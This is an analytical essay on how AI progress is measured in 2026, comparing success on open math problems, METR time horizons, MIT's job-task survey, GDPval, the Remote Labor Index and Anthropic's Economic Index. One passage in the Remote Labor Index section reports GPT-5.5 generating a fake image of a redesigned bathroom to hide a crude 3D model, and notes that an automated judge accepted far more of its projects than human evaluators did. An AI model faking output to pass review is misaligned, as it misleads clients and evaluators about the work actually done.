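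Choosing famous problems avoids part of this difficulty, because many able people have usually tried them. In December 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. The recent pace is about 70 times the earlier average. The solved problems include the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the help of internal Claude models.

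djbinder found no support for the idea that models mainly search for counterexamples, which can take luck and patience more than insight. If they did, these results would be easier to reconcile with older views of AI. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results from the past decade.

Experts' sense of what was within reach was no better a guide than a problem's age. In October an OpenAI model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2, and until then nobody had ruled out zeros in any strip of fixed width. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens called it a result "that I thought was complete science fiction". The full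 hypothesis was proved about six weeks later.

Another reaction in the same collection suggests why people and models can differ so much in which mathematics problems they find hard. Roman Sauer described a favourite trick, replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. He had used it in a paper, which another mathematician extended in a later one. The model used the trick and both papers to solve two problems that Sauer considered as far apart as they could be. A problem may be hard for people because its specialists don't know the right technique, which is less of an obstacle for a model trained on the literature of every field. The evidence for this explanation is one mathematician's account of two proofs.

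### How many problems the model tried

The zeta function result was part of a much larger release. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers of results from an internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

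The model therefore made progress on 372 of the 4,000 problems, or 9.3%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put full solutions at 63% of the 372 and special cases at another 27%. That gives about 234 full solutions, or 5.9% of the 4,000 problems. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers, which barely changes either rate.

The 372 successes show that the model can solve open problems, but judging how hard such problems are for it also requires the total of 4,000. The same number of successes would be 93% of 400 problems but under 1% of 40,000. For earlier announcements, people had to guess the success rate. In August, the newsletter Understanding AI carried an estimate that OpenAI had succeeded on at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried for a previous set of results. Leech and colleagues give a success rate of 45% for an announcement before the October release. The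 drop to 9.3% doesn't necessarily mean that the newer results came from a weaker model, since a list of 4,000 problems probably includes many that are less promising.

The effort per problem matters as much as the number of problems. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent and took about three hours of ordinary computing on average. The 9.3% is therefore close to a success rate for one attempt using fairly little computing, and repeated attempts would probably raise it. The zeta function result was an exception, because OpenAI obtained it outside its standard procedure. The count of 32 famous problems does not give a comparable success rate, because it adds up everyone's successes over six months, however many attempts they made. AI companies also had strong reasons to concentrate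 on famous problems.

OpenAI's numbers also allow a rough test of whether more important problems were harder for the model. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by having language models compare pairs of them on fame, reach and scientific value. Leech and colleagues count 90 of these 500 among OpenAI's results. If the model tried all 500, it made progress on 18% of them. The other 282 results came from the remaining 3,500 problems, a rate of 8%. If it tried fewer than 500 of the top problems, the gap is even wider. The more important problems were therefore not harder for the model, and may have been easier. Part of the gap could come from counting special cases, because a famous problem usually has many weaker versions to prove. Importance also differs from difficulty, though mathematicians have surely spent more effort on the top 500 than on most of the rest.

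Fixing a list of problems before any model has tried them avoids much of this guesswork. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes such a list, with problems graded by significance on the advice of mathematicians. Epoch AI built it because a single success is only an "existence proof" that AI can do important work. By August, AI systems had solved 3 of the 50 problems, mostly less interesting ones.

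### Open problems and expense claims

By success rate alone, open mathematical problems are still harder for models than office work. OpenAI's model made progress on 9.3% of its problems, while Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the computer workflows. The two rates are strikingly close, given that skilled people finish a typical workflow in under two hours but had failed for decades to solve many of the mathematical problems.

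If a single success curve with METR's slope of 0.6 covered both the workflows and the open mathematics problems, the drop from 20.6% to 9.3% would correspond to about one and a half doublings of human time. That would make an open problem a task of under five hours. The two rates come from different models, four months apart, and partial progress counts in mathematics but not in the workflow score. No plausible correction for these differences would raise the estimate from five hours to decades.

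The two kinds of task differ in ways that human completion time doesn't measure. The statement of a mathematical problem fully defines success, and it doesn't change while the model is thinking. A model can check each step, and a program such as Lean can confirm the finished proof, as it did for 42% of the 372 problems. The expense claim is easy for a person who knows where the old report is and notices the new email. An agent has to find both on a screen that keeps changing, and it gets no warning if it misses one.

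## MIT's sample of tasks from job descriptions

METR and the developers of OSWorld chose or wrote their own tasks, which may have affected how well the time people need predicted AI's success. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), researchers at MIT FutureTech started instead from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of the tasks that make up each occupation. They had experienced workers rate AI answers to thousands of examples of these tasks. AI's success depended so little on how long the work takes people that the researchers expect AI to take over tasks gradually.

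The July 2026 version uses more than 60,000 ratings of how 41 models did on 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. The newest model came out in August 2025, so the success rates are already out of date, but the shape of the success curve is still informative.

### Which work the sample leaves out

| Step | Tasks left | Work left out |
|---|---|---|
| Full O*NET list | 18,786 | None |
| GPT-4 estimates that a text-only model could save more than 10% of the time | 11,768 | Mostly physical or in-person work |
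| GPT-5 writes enough self-contained, text-only examples | 11,536 | Tasks that don't fit this format |
| Workers have rated at least one example | 6,648 | Tasks still waiting for raters |

Filtering by GPT-4's estimates removed 37% of the list, including work like surgery and hands-on repairs. Manual occupations stayed in the sample because some of their tasks are text-based. Models succeeded on more than 70% of the tasks in installation, maintenance and repair, but these tasks didn't test whether AI can do hands-on repairs.

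GPT-5 then wrote examples of up to 150 words for each remaining task. It checked that each example covered a meaningful part of the task, needed only text as output and contained all the necessary information. This step removed only 232 tasks, but it also removed much of the work from the others, because a model never had to look for a missing file, ask a client what they wanted or revise its work after feedback.

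Each rater had at least six months' experience in the occupation and first had to confirm that an example was realistic and representative. If it wasn't, the rater got another one. No task ran out of examples, so this check improved the examples without removing any tasks. The tasks still waiting for raters are probably not a random subset, because some occupations are harder to survey. Mertens and colleagues think those occupations may also be harder to automate, in which case the success rates are too high.

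One five-minute task is to split a restaurant bill three ways, with a happy-hour discount and different taxes on food and alcohol. A one-week task is to design a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturer with 1,200 employees. Models had one attempt at each task and at most 700 words.

Raters weren't told that AI had written the answers. They scored each one from 1 to 9, as a manager would judge it. A 1 means starting from scratch, and 4 to 6 means the answer is useful after editing. A 7 is minimally sufficient as it stands, an 8 is average quality and a 9 is superior. Mertens and colleagues count 7 or more as a success. The median score was 7, so slightly stricter raters could have turned many successes into failures.

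### A nearly flat success curve

The curve fitted to all the ratings is

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(human time in minutes)

A tenfold increase in human time lowers the log-odds of success by 0.27, which would reduce a 60% success rate by 6.6 percentage points. The formula must use minutes, because it then gives 60% for the median task of 165 minutes (2.75 hours), matching the average success rate in the data. Using hours would give 71%.

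The time a task takes people predicts average success far better than individual ratings. When Mertens and colleagues grouped the examples into bands by this time, a straight line explained about 90% of the variation in average success between bands. For individual ratings, a comparable statistic (the pseudo-R²) was only about 0.005. Comparing tasks within the same occupation made the slope even flatter, at 0.17.

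In about half of the job families, O*NET's broad groups of occupations, the slope is statistically indistinguishable from zero, though length may still matter in some of them. The same was true of 16 of the 22 families in the paper's first version, from March 2026, which had about 17,000 ratings, so some of the slopes that looked flat were just imprecisely estimated. Legal work had a slope of 0.04 with a standard error of 0.32, which is compatible with a slope more than twice as steep as the pooled one. Personal care had the steepest slope, at 0.93.

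### How a flat curve produces a long horizon

The fitted log-odds reach zero when log₁₀(human time) is 1.02 / 0.27, or about 3.8, so the 50% time horizon is about 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours. This figure is extrapolated from shorter tasks, since 90% of the ratings are for tasks that take people 25 hours or less. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of under three seconds, which is shorter than any task in the survey.

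Small changes in the success rate greatly change such a horizon. Raising the log-odds by 0.1 adds 2.5 percentage points to a success rate of 50%, but multiplies the horizon by 2.3, from 100 hours to about 235. The standard for success affects the horizon just as much. The table shows the results of the July fits for models with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

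| Standard for success | Success on a task of median length | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient (7 or more) | 64% | 195 hours |
| Average quality (8 or more) | 54% | 9 hours |
| Superior quality (9) | 30% | 3 seconds |

The flat slope also makes progress look very fast when someone expresses it as a doubling time. For the best models of each quarter, Mertens and colleagues fitted

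log-odds of success = 0.44 − 0.308 × log₁₀(human time in minutes) + 0.411 × (years since January 2023)

The reported doubling time of 2.7 months and the reported gain of 8 to 10 percentage points a year measure the same progress in different units. Doubling the time a task takes a person lowers a model's log-odds of success by 0.308 × 0.301, or 0.093. Models gain 0.411 in log-odds a year, so they offset a doubling in 0.093 / 0.411 years, or 2.7 months. A gain of 0.411 also raises a success rate from 50% to 60%, or from 70% to 78%.

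This formula soon gives absurd horizons. It implies that the best models of August 2025 succeeded on 70% of tasks of median length and had a horizon of about 1,300 hours, whereas METR estimated a horizon of a little over two hours for GPT-5, released that month. If the trend continued to the start of 2030, success on the median task would rise to 93% and the horizon to almost a billion hours. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates for this reason. They note that a tiny upward shift in an almost flat line produces an extremely short doubling time.

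### Crashing waves and rising tides

Mertens and colleagues describe two ways automation could arrive. If models' success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer, AI resembles a crashing wave, and models soon go from almost always failing at tasks beyond a certain length to almost always succeeding at them. If the success rate falls only gradually, AI resembles a rising tide, and models get somewhat better at short and long tasks at the same time.

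At METR's average slope, a model succeeds about 12% of the time on a task ten times as long as its horizon. With METR's doubling time of 131 days since 2023, success on that task rises to 50% after 14 months and to 88% after another 14. The same rise from 12% to 88% would take almost ten years at the pace in MIT's data, but even METR's two years and four months is slow for a wave.

If automation comes as a crashing wave, someone whose projects take weeks could watch models fail at them until shortly before automation becomes possible. People with shorter tasks would be affected earlier, so moving to longer projects would delay the impact on them. If automation comes as a rising tide, moving to longer projects offers little protection, but workers can see models doing part of their work adequately years before the models do nearly all of it. "The key point is that this gives us time," Mertens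 told Murray, in *How will AI automation hit*.

However, workers may get little warning even if average success rises gradually. Suppose models master ten of every hundred tasks each year, going from constant failure to constant success on each one within a month. If the order is unrelated to task length, the success curve is flat across task lengths and average success rises by ten points a year. The average follows the rising tide pattern, but a worker who depends on one or two of those tasks sees models master them suddenly. This is plausible because GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed on most of METR's tasks near its horizon. MIT's survey can't rule it out because each model answered each example only once.

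The projections also assume that progress continues at the same pace. Murray reports an estimate by Mertens and colleagues that success at the minimally sufficient standard could reach 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030. They consider this an upper bound, because growth in computing power and algorithmic improvement may slow. Even at the current pace, going from 90% to 99% would take almost six years, which matters wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

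These success rates don't measure how much work employers can automate. An employer would have to supply the information contained in the examples, and connecting a model to a company's systems may cost more than it saves. Automating some of an occupation's tasks can raise or lower wages, depending on how much expertise those tasks require compared with the rest of the job.

### Why METR's curve is steeper

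When Mertens and colleagues fitted one curve to METR's data, they got a slope of 1.08, four times as steep as their own. Removing the tasks that take people only seconds reduced it only to 0.99, so those tasks don't explain the difference. METR's average slope for single models is steeper, at about 2.0 for a tenfold increase in human time, probably because pooling weak and strong models flattens the curve. Mertens and colleagues found no sign of this flattening in their own data, where the curves for single models aren't systematically steeper than the pooled one.

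They suggest that the kind of work may matter more, since METR's software tasks have more definite answers than most office work. But in the March version, the slope for computer and mathematical occupations was only 0.25, slightly flatter than the pooled slope at the time. So the difference probably comes more from how the two groups ran and scored the tasks than from the occupations.

The models' age isn't a good explanation for the gap with METR's slope either. Mertens and colleagues found no significant change in the slope between older and newer models. Larger models had a steeper slope than smaller ones (0.32 against 0.23) because their advantage was greatest on short tasks, but both slopes are far below METR's.

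#### One answer instead of a week's work

In MIT's survey, a model writes at most 700 words whether the job takes a person five minutes or a week. Someone who spends a week designing a leadership programme would probably consult managers, compare options and work out the budget in detail. The model only describes a programme, so its work increases much less than the person's time as tasks get longer. An agent in METR's tests has to carry out the whole task, and a mistake along the way can ruin the result.

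Scoring may widen this gap. One model charged the full happy-hour price for each half of a shared plate of calamari, which a rater can catch with a calculator, but a flaw in a leadership programme might not appear until months after the company adopts it. If raters miss more errors in answers to long tasks, those tasks will look easier than they are. Human judges aren't always lenient. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it assessed their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. But MIT's raters judged written answers without having to use them.

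#### Errors in the reported times

Human times in the survey are raters' own estimates, and random errors in them flatten the curve. If someone reports a two-hour task as taking ten hours, an easy task is counted among the long ones. Mertens and colleagues simulated this by starting with a slope of 1.08 and adding random errors to the reported times. The slope fell to 0.27 only when the median error was a factor of 5.5, which they call implausibly large.

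This simulation adds errors to the reported times as if they were correct, but they already contain errors. As a rough rule, such errors multiply the slope by the share of the variation in reported times (on a logarithmic scale) that is real. For errors to reduce the slope from 1.08 to 0.27, only a quarter of the variation would have to be real. The middle 80% of reported times run from half an hour to 25 hours, and a median error of about a factor of 2.4 would be enough to produce the other three-quarters of the variation.

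An error of that size is plausible, because the spread METR measured in its researchers' estimates implies a median error of about a factor of two. Errors that large in MIT's survey would cut a slope of 1.08 to about 0.57, and raters recruited online may well be less accurate than METR's researchers. The true times probably also span a narrower range, because GPT-5's instructions required every example to have a good answer of no more than three pages.

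#### Noisy ratings

Errors in the ratings also flatten the curve. In medical statistics, *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* uses a hypothetical trial in which 80% of treated patients and 40% of the others respond. If doctors misclassified a fifth of the responders and a fifth of the non-responders, they would record response rates of 68% and 44%, shrinking the difference from 40 points to 24. *Estimating a Logistic Discrimination Functions* warns that ignoring such errors generally biases slopes towards zero. If raters accepted some bad answers and rejected some good ones, the measured difference between short and long tasks would shrink in the same way.

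MIT's data can't show how noisy the ratings are, because only one person rated each example. Other studies of similar judgements found weak agreement between raters. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), pairs of trained raters who graded the same documents had a weighted kappa of 0.21, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts rated AI advice, and the average rank correlation between two experts was 0.16.

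If raters' mistakes are independent and equally common in both directions, agreement this low corresponds to wrong verdicts on 27% to 30% of answers. Those errors would shrink a slope by more than half. Combined with time errors like METR's, they would reduce a slope of 1.08 to about 0.25, close to MIT's result. The calculation is rough because the agreement figures come from finer scales and other tasks. A different statistic for the trained raters, an intraclass correlation of 0.56, suggests less noise.

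Two results in MIT's data also suggest that the ratings aren't very noisy. Raters who failed one of four attention checks produced almost the same slope as those who failed none (0.272 and 0.267), so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the slope, though careful raters can still disagree. If raters rejected 27% of good answers, no model could score above 73%, but the fitted success rate for the best models of August 2025 is 78% on five-minute tasks. Rating errors could therefore explain the slope only if most of them were bad answers that raters accepted.

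#### Evidence from the pace of progress

The yearly gain helps separate these explanations. Mertens and colleagues derive their formula from the idea that a task requires a chain of steps, any of which can go wrong:

slope = γ / σ

yearly gain = ρ / σ

Here γ is how quickly the number of steps grows with human time, ρ is how quickly models become able to complete longer chains, and σ is how much success varies unpredictably between tasks of the same length. Noisy ratings act like a larger σ, so they shrink both the slope and the yearly gain but leave the doubling time roughly unchanged. Errors in human times flatten the slope without affecting the yearly gain, which makes the estimated doubling time too short.

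The log-odds of success rose by about 1.7 a year on METR's tasks, compared with 0.41 on MIT's. Noisy ratings could explain this gap, but errors in the times can't. Models may also have improved more slowly at office writing than at programming, because AI companies train them heavily on tasks that a program can score. Having a second worker rate a few hundred of the same answers would help to distinguish noisy ratings from slower improvement. Timing people on a few hundred examples would show how much of the reported range of human times is real.

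## Other samples of paid work, and what each says about automation

MIT's researchers drew their tasks from job descriptions. Three other projects sampled paid work in different ways and got very different results. In OpenAI's GDPval, published in October 2025, the best model did at least as well as an experienced professional on nearly half of the office tasks. In the Remote Labor Index, published the same month by the data company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, the best agent completed 2.5% of the freelance projects. Anthropic's Economic Index covers whatever people ask its Claude models to do, and about two-thirds of chats from November 2025 counted as successes.

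### Where the tasks came from

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) draws its tasks from the nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of US GDP. Within these, the researchers picked 44 occupations that consist mainly of computer work and have the highest total earnings. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product made by the professional, such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. The researchers left out manual work and tasks that require talking to people, using a company's private software or having a lot of unwritten knowledge. They report scores for 220 of the tasks, which take a median of five hours by the professionals' estimates.

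For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues started with the 64 categories of work on the freelance site Upwork. They bought most of their projects from freelancers who had already done the work, and kept 240 in 23 categories. The projects include animated advertisements, floor plans, 3D models and browser games. The freelancers reported a median of 11.5 hours and $200 per project.

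The researchers excluded projects that need teamwork or contact with the client, and those whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also left out most writing, because AI could already do many of those projects. Excluding writing makes the index more useful for tracking progress, but a worse estimate of how much freelance work AI can do. If writing had made up a fifth of the projects and AI had succeeded on half of those, the first top score would have been 12% instead of 2.5%.

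The Economic Index draws its tasks from actual use of Anthropic's AI models. The January edition (Anthropic, 2026) is based on a million conversations from the company's chat service, Claude.ai, and a million requests that customers' software sent through its programming interface (API), all from one week in November 2025. A Claude model matched each to a task in O*NET, the list that MIT's researchers also used, and estimated how long a person would need to do it without AI. The estimates averaged 3.1 hours for chats and 1.7 hours for API requests.

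This sample leans heavily towards programming. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) reports that people in computer and mathematical occupations make up about 30% of respondents to its user survey, similar to those occupations' share of Claude usage. These occupations make up 4% of US employment.

### Who decides whether the work is good enough

In GDPval, experts from the same occupation read the request and rank two or more unlabelled pieces of work. The model succeeds if an expert prefers its work to the professional's or considers them equally good. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the first results, at 47.6%. In the project's updated results, the top model reached about 74%.

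Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs a version of GDPval called GDPval-AA. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with an Elo rating of 1866, and the next two models are within ten points, so the three are almost level. Elo ratings summarise how often competitors beat each other, but they can't be converted into a success rate against professionals.

For the Remote Labor Index, evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. Three people judge each project and the majority decides. Mazeika and colleagues report 94.4% agreement between evaluators, but this is weak evidence of reliability because nearly all the work is bad. Two people who each rejected a random 97% of it would also agree 94% of the time. The researchers' own checks are better evidence. They reviewed every success, and found no wrongly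 rejected work in a random sample of 50 projects.

Scores on the index rose slowly at first and then quickly. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 4.2%, Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the scores Anthropic published in November, which were 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

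Larger budgets and new tools contributed to the rise, along with better models. The first agents could spend at most $30 per project. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents tested in mid-2026 had up to 24 hours, $50 to $150 and more than 30 professional design, video and audio programs. A second agent also criticised each draft until it approved it or the money ran out. Running an old model with the new tools would show how much the tools contributed.

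In the Economic Index, Claude itself judges whether each task succeeded. It counted 67% of chats and 49% of API requests as successes. Anthropic checked these judgements against a researcher's on a small set of transcripts and describes them as "directionally accurate".

The Center for AI Safety's experience is a reason to be cautious about such judgements. It built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. But the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, and an evaluator has to open the actual 3D model to see that it is crude.

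### Whether long or expensive tasks were harder

On GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues found that AI models succeeded most often on tasks that take people up to two hours, and steadily less often on longer ones. They did not measure price separately, because they calculated each task's value by multiplying its estimated time by the occupation's median wage.

On the Remote Labor Index, success rates stayed level or rose slightly as projects got longer, so the Center for AI Safety declined to calculate a time horizon. It notes, for example, that a skilled person can quickly transcribe music or test a real-time game, which current models can't do, while models finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours.

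This result rests on only 38 successful projects for Fable 5, 20 for Opus 4.8 and 15 for GPT-5.5, but that is enough to rule out a slope like METR's. The mean and median times imply that about two-thirds of the projects took between 3 and 45 hours. At METR's average slope, the odds of success would be about ten times as high on a 3-hour project as on a 45-hour one, which would be hard to miss. At the slope MIT found, they would be only 1.4 times as high, a difference that could easily go undetected with so few successes. Human time might also predict success within a single category, such as web development, even though it doesn't across all 23 categories.

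Price also predicted little about success, as far as the first results show. The best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects and earned 1.2% of the money available, with six projects worth $1,720 in total. Those six averaged $287, above the median price of $200. A few very expensive projects account for much of the money available, so the lower percentage doesn't show that Manus did better on cheap work. Price and time were closely related (a correlation of 0.785 between their logarithms), so they are not independent tests.

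In the Economic Index, longer tasks succeeded less often. The success rate for API tasks fell from around 60% on tasks of under an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more, and Anthropic's fitted line reaches 50% at 3.5 hours. In chats, the success rate fell much more slowly, and Anthropic extrapolated that it would reach 50% at about 19 hours. METR's horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading Claude model at the time, was about two hours.

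| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Economic Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling frame | 44 mostly digital occupations | Upwork's categories of freelance work | A week of Claude usage |
| Who chose the tasks | Professionals in each occupation | Freelancers selling past work, then researchers | Users |
| Human time | Median 5 hours | Median 11.5 hours | Mean 3.1 hours (chat), 1.7 hours (API) |
| Success means | An expert finds it at least as good as a professional's work | A reasonable client would accept it in place of the freelancer's | Claude judges that the task succeeded |
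| First top score, or average success | 47.6% | 2.5% | 67% (chat), 49% (API) |
| Later top score | About 74% | 41.3% | |
| Did success fall with human time? | Yes | No | Yes, but slowly in chats |

### Why GPT-5 scored 39% on one test and 1.7% on another

In 2025, GPT-5 did well enough on 39% of GDPval comparisons but completed only 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index projects. The projects' greater length explains little of this gap. The median project takes 2.3 times as long as the median GDPval task, which at METR's slope would lower a 39% success rate only to about 24%.

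A stricter standard doesn't explain the gap either. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the work on which GPT-5 lost to a professional. The experts rated about 29% of it as bad or catastrophic, and most of the rest as usable or better than the professional's. GPT-5 therefore produced unusable work on only about 18% of GDPval comparisons, while evaluators judged that clients would reject more than 98% of its freelance projects.

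The kind of work probably explains most of the gap. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which a model can produce by writing text and code. Many freelance projects require video, 3D models or architectural drawings, and an agent has to look at the result to judge its quality. Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in 46% of the agents' work, including childlike drawings and a house that changed appearance from one view to the next. Agents did best on sound effects, logos, report writing and interactive charts, where a single tool or some code was enough.

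The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 both did better on GDPval tasks involving files than on plain text, which suggests that handling files was not itself the obstacle. Claude won 45% to 50% of comparisons involving spreadsheets, PDFs, presentations and other files. The Decoder suspects that neat formatting impressed the experts. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the text tasks also come from different occupations, so files are not the only difference between the two sets of tasks.

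Whole projects also have more places where one mistake can make the project fail. One client wanted five short animations of a pair of earbuds, along with 3D models of the earbuds and their case. If the battery is wrong in one clip or a model file won't open, the project fails, however good the rest is. About 36% of the agents' work was incomplete, including videos lasting eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and 18% had corrupted files. A GDPval task more often requires one product, with a description in the request of what it should contain.

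The two scores therefore support different claims. GDPval is evidence that models can now match professionals on most well-specified office documents. The Remote Labor Index shows how often an agent can deliver a finished media or design project unaided, and a score of 41.3% means clients would still reject more than half of the projects. Reviewing such benchmarks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI to become more useful as scores on both rise. But they consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could automate a whole profession.

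A fixed set of past projects may also become less representative of freelance work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours.

### People bring the tasks they expect to work

Every GDPval task goes to every model, but people choose which tasks to bring to Claude. They have usually learned from experience what it does badly, and it makes no sense to spend 20 minutes explaining a task it will probably fail. Anthropic acknowledges that the success rates it reports therefore reflect users' judgement as well as Claude's ability.

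Claude's measured time horizon can be much longer if people hold back tasks they expect it to fail. Suppose people have 100 one-hour tasks, of which Claude could do 70, and 100 ten-hour tasks, of which it could do 30. A success curve through these two points crosses 50% at about 3.2 hours. Now suppose people recognise half of the tasks Claude would fail and don't give it those. Claude then succeeds on 82% of the 85 one-hour tasks it receives and 46% of the 65 ten-hour tasks. The same model now appears to have a horizon of about eight hours.

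People also have reason to be choosier about long tasks, which take more effort to explain and check. If they hold back 80% of the ten-hour tasks that would fail, Claude receives only 44 of these tasks and succeeds on 68%. The curve becomes much flatter, and the apparent horizon rises to about 95 hours. With very short tasks, people may do the easy ones themselves and bring only those that give them trouble, which would flatten the curve further.

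Besides selection, the long horizon in chats may also arise because users can correct Claude halfway through, so a ten-hour task may reach it as a series of short ones. Each API record, by contrast, contains a single request and response. The 19-hour figure is therefore better understood as the length of task that a person and Claude can complete together when the person has picked the task.

User selection also makes the Economic Index a poor way to track progress. As Anthropic notes, people bring harder problems to a better model, so its success rate may not rise. To separate the model's ability from users' choice of tasks, researchers could ask people to record the tasks they decided not to bring to Claude, then test Claude on a random sample of those tasks.

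### Why ten-minute tasks are not all automated

Soon after METR published its first time horizons, Epoch AI asked why those horizons had so little visible effect on ordinary work. The best models had a horizon of about an hour, yet people were still writing their own emails, most of which take much less time. Epoch AI gave three main reasons and considered each strong enough to explain why people still did many ten-minute tasks.

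It described the large differences in horizons between domains as probably the most important factor. In chess, a calculation like METR's would have given computers of the early 1990s a horizon of hours or days, though they couldn't do a day's work in an office. By contrast, the best agents when it was written succeeded on only about 40% of OSWorld's two-minute computer tasks.

The second reason was reliability. METR's 80% horizon was about a quarter of its 50% horizon, and 80% success means odds of four to one. As a crude extrapolation, if the horizon keeps shrinking in proportion as the odds rise, the horizon at 99% success, or odds of 99 to one, would be about a hundredth of the 50% horizon. A 50% horizon of an hour would then correspond to a 99% horizon of about 36 seconds.

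Both reasons are now weaker. Agents succeed on most of the short tasks in OSWorld. If the 50% horizon for software is about 40 hours, the same crude rule gives a 99% horizon of 24 minutes. Unreliability alone would then no longer explain why a ten-minute software task still needs a person.

Epoch AI's third reason has held up better. Real tasks come bundled with other tasks and require information that the model doesn't have. To answer an email about a possible job, a model needs information about whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free. To follow up on a project, it needs a record of what people said in a meeting. A person might spend ten minutes on such an email, but that figure excludes the months they spent learning what to write. Giving a model access to a calendar is easy, but recording everyone's conversations would raise privacy and security problems.

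In a small GDPval experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data and what format to use. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

Epoch AI has since tested models on its own staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Models had to find the context and use the tools themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Epoch AI is one small research organisation, but its tasks require models to find some of the context that GDPval supplies in the request.

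### From tasks to jobs

A simple way to estimate how much of a job AI can do is to count how many of its tasks AI can do. Anthropic found that in 49% of jobs, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. It then weighted each task by the time workers spend on it and by Claude's success rate, which changed the results for some occupations. People used Claude for only two of data entry workers' nine tasks, but one of those, entering data from documents, takes up most of the workers' time. They used it for half of microbiologists' tasks, but not for the laboratory work that takes microbiologists longest. Allowing for Claude's failures also cut Anthropic's estimate of the gain in US productivity growth from 1.8 to about 1.0 percentage points a year.

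Many jobs also include work away from a screen. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but adds that this leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is "just one task among many".

Weighting tasks by time can still be misleading, because a step that takes a person almost no time can hold up everything else. Suppose an auction house employs a specialist to value violins. Each valuation takes six hours of researching past sales, comparing photographs and writing, plus five minutes of handling the violin to check whether a crack goes through the wood. A model that does the six hours of work perfectly has taken over almost 99% of the specialist's time on each valuation, but the auction house can't issue the valuation until someone has checked the violin by hand.

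The specialist's job still changes a great deal. One person can value 73 times as many violins if only the five-minute check remains, or about ten times as many if they also have to spend half an hour reading the model's draft. Whether the auction house then needs fewer specialists depends on how many more people want a valuation when it costs less.

Patwardhan and colleagues estimated a similar limit for GDPval. A professional takes 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt, while GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes to produce one. If nobody checks its work, GPT-5 is 90 times as fast as the professional. If the professional reviews one attempt per task and redoes the 61% of tasks where it isn't good enough, the average time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. A model whose work was always good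 enough would raise this to 3.6 times. For a much larger speedup, the professional would have to review the work faster or review only some of it.

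## AI research work: delegated tasks and tasks that need judgement

AI companies track agents' ability to do AI research more closely than their ability to do any other paid work. Agents that could do this research would help to build their own successors, which might speed up progress on every other kind of work. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had doubled their success rate since March on some of the tasks its researchers gave them. But when METR reported that month on research tasks that call for judgement, its staff considered none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful.

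### From researchers' sessions to success rates

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI described its basic method for assessing the coding agents its researchers use throughout the day, often several at once. An AI agent classified each task by whether it had succeeded, based on the researchers' sessions. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed and counted how often researchers intervened.

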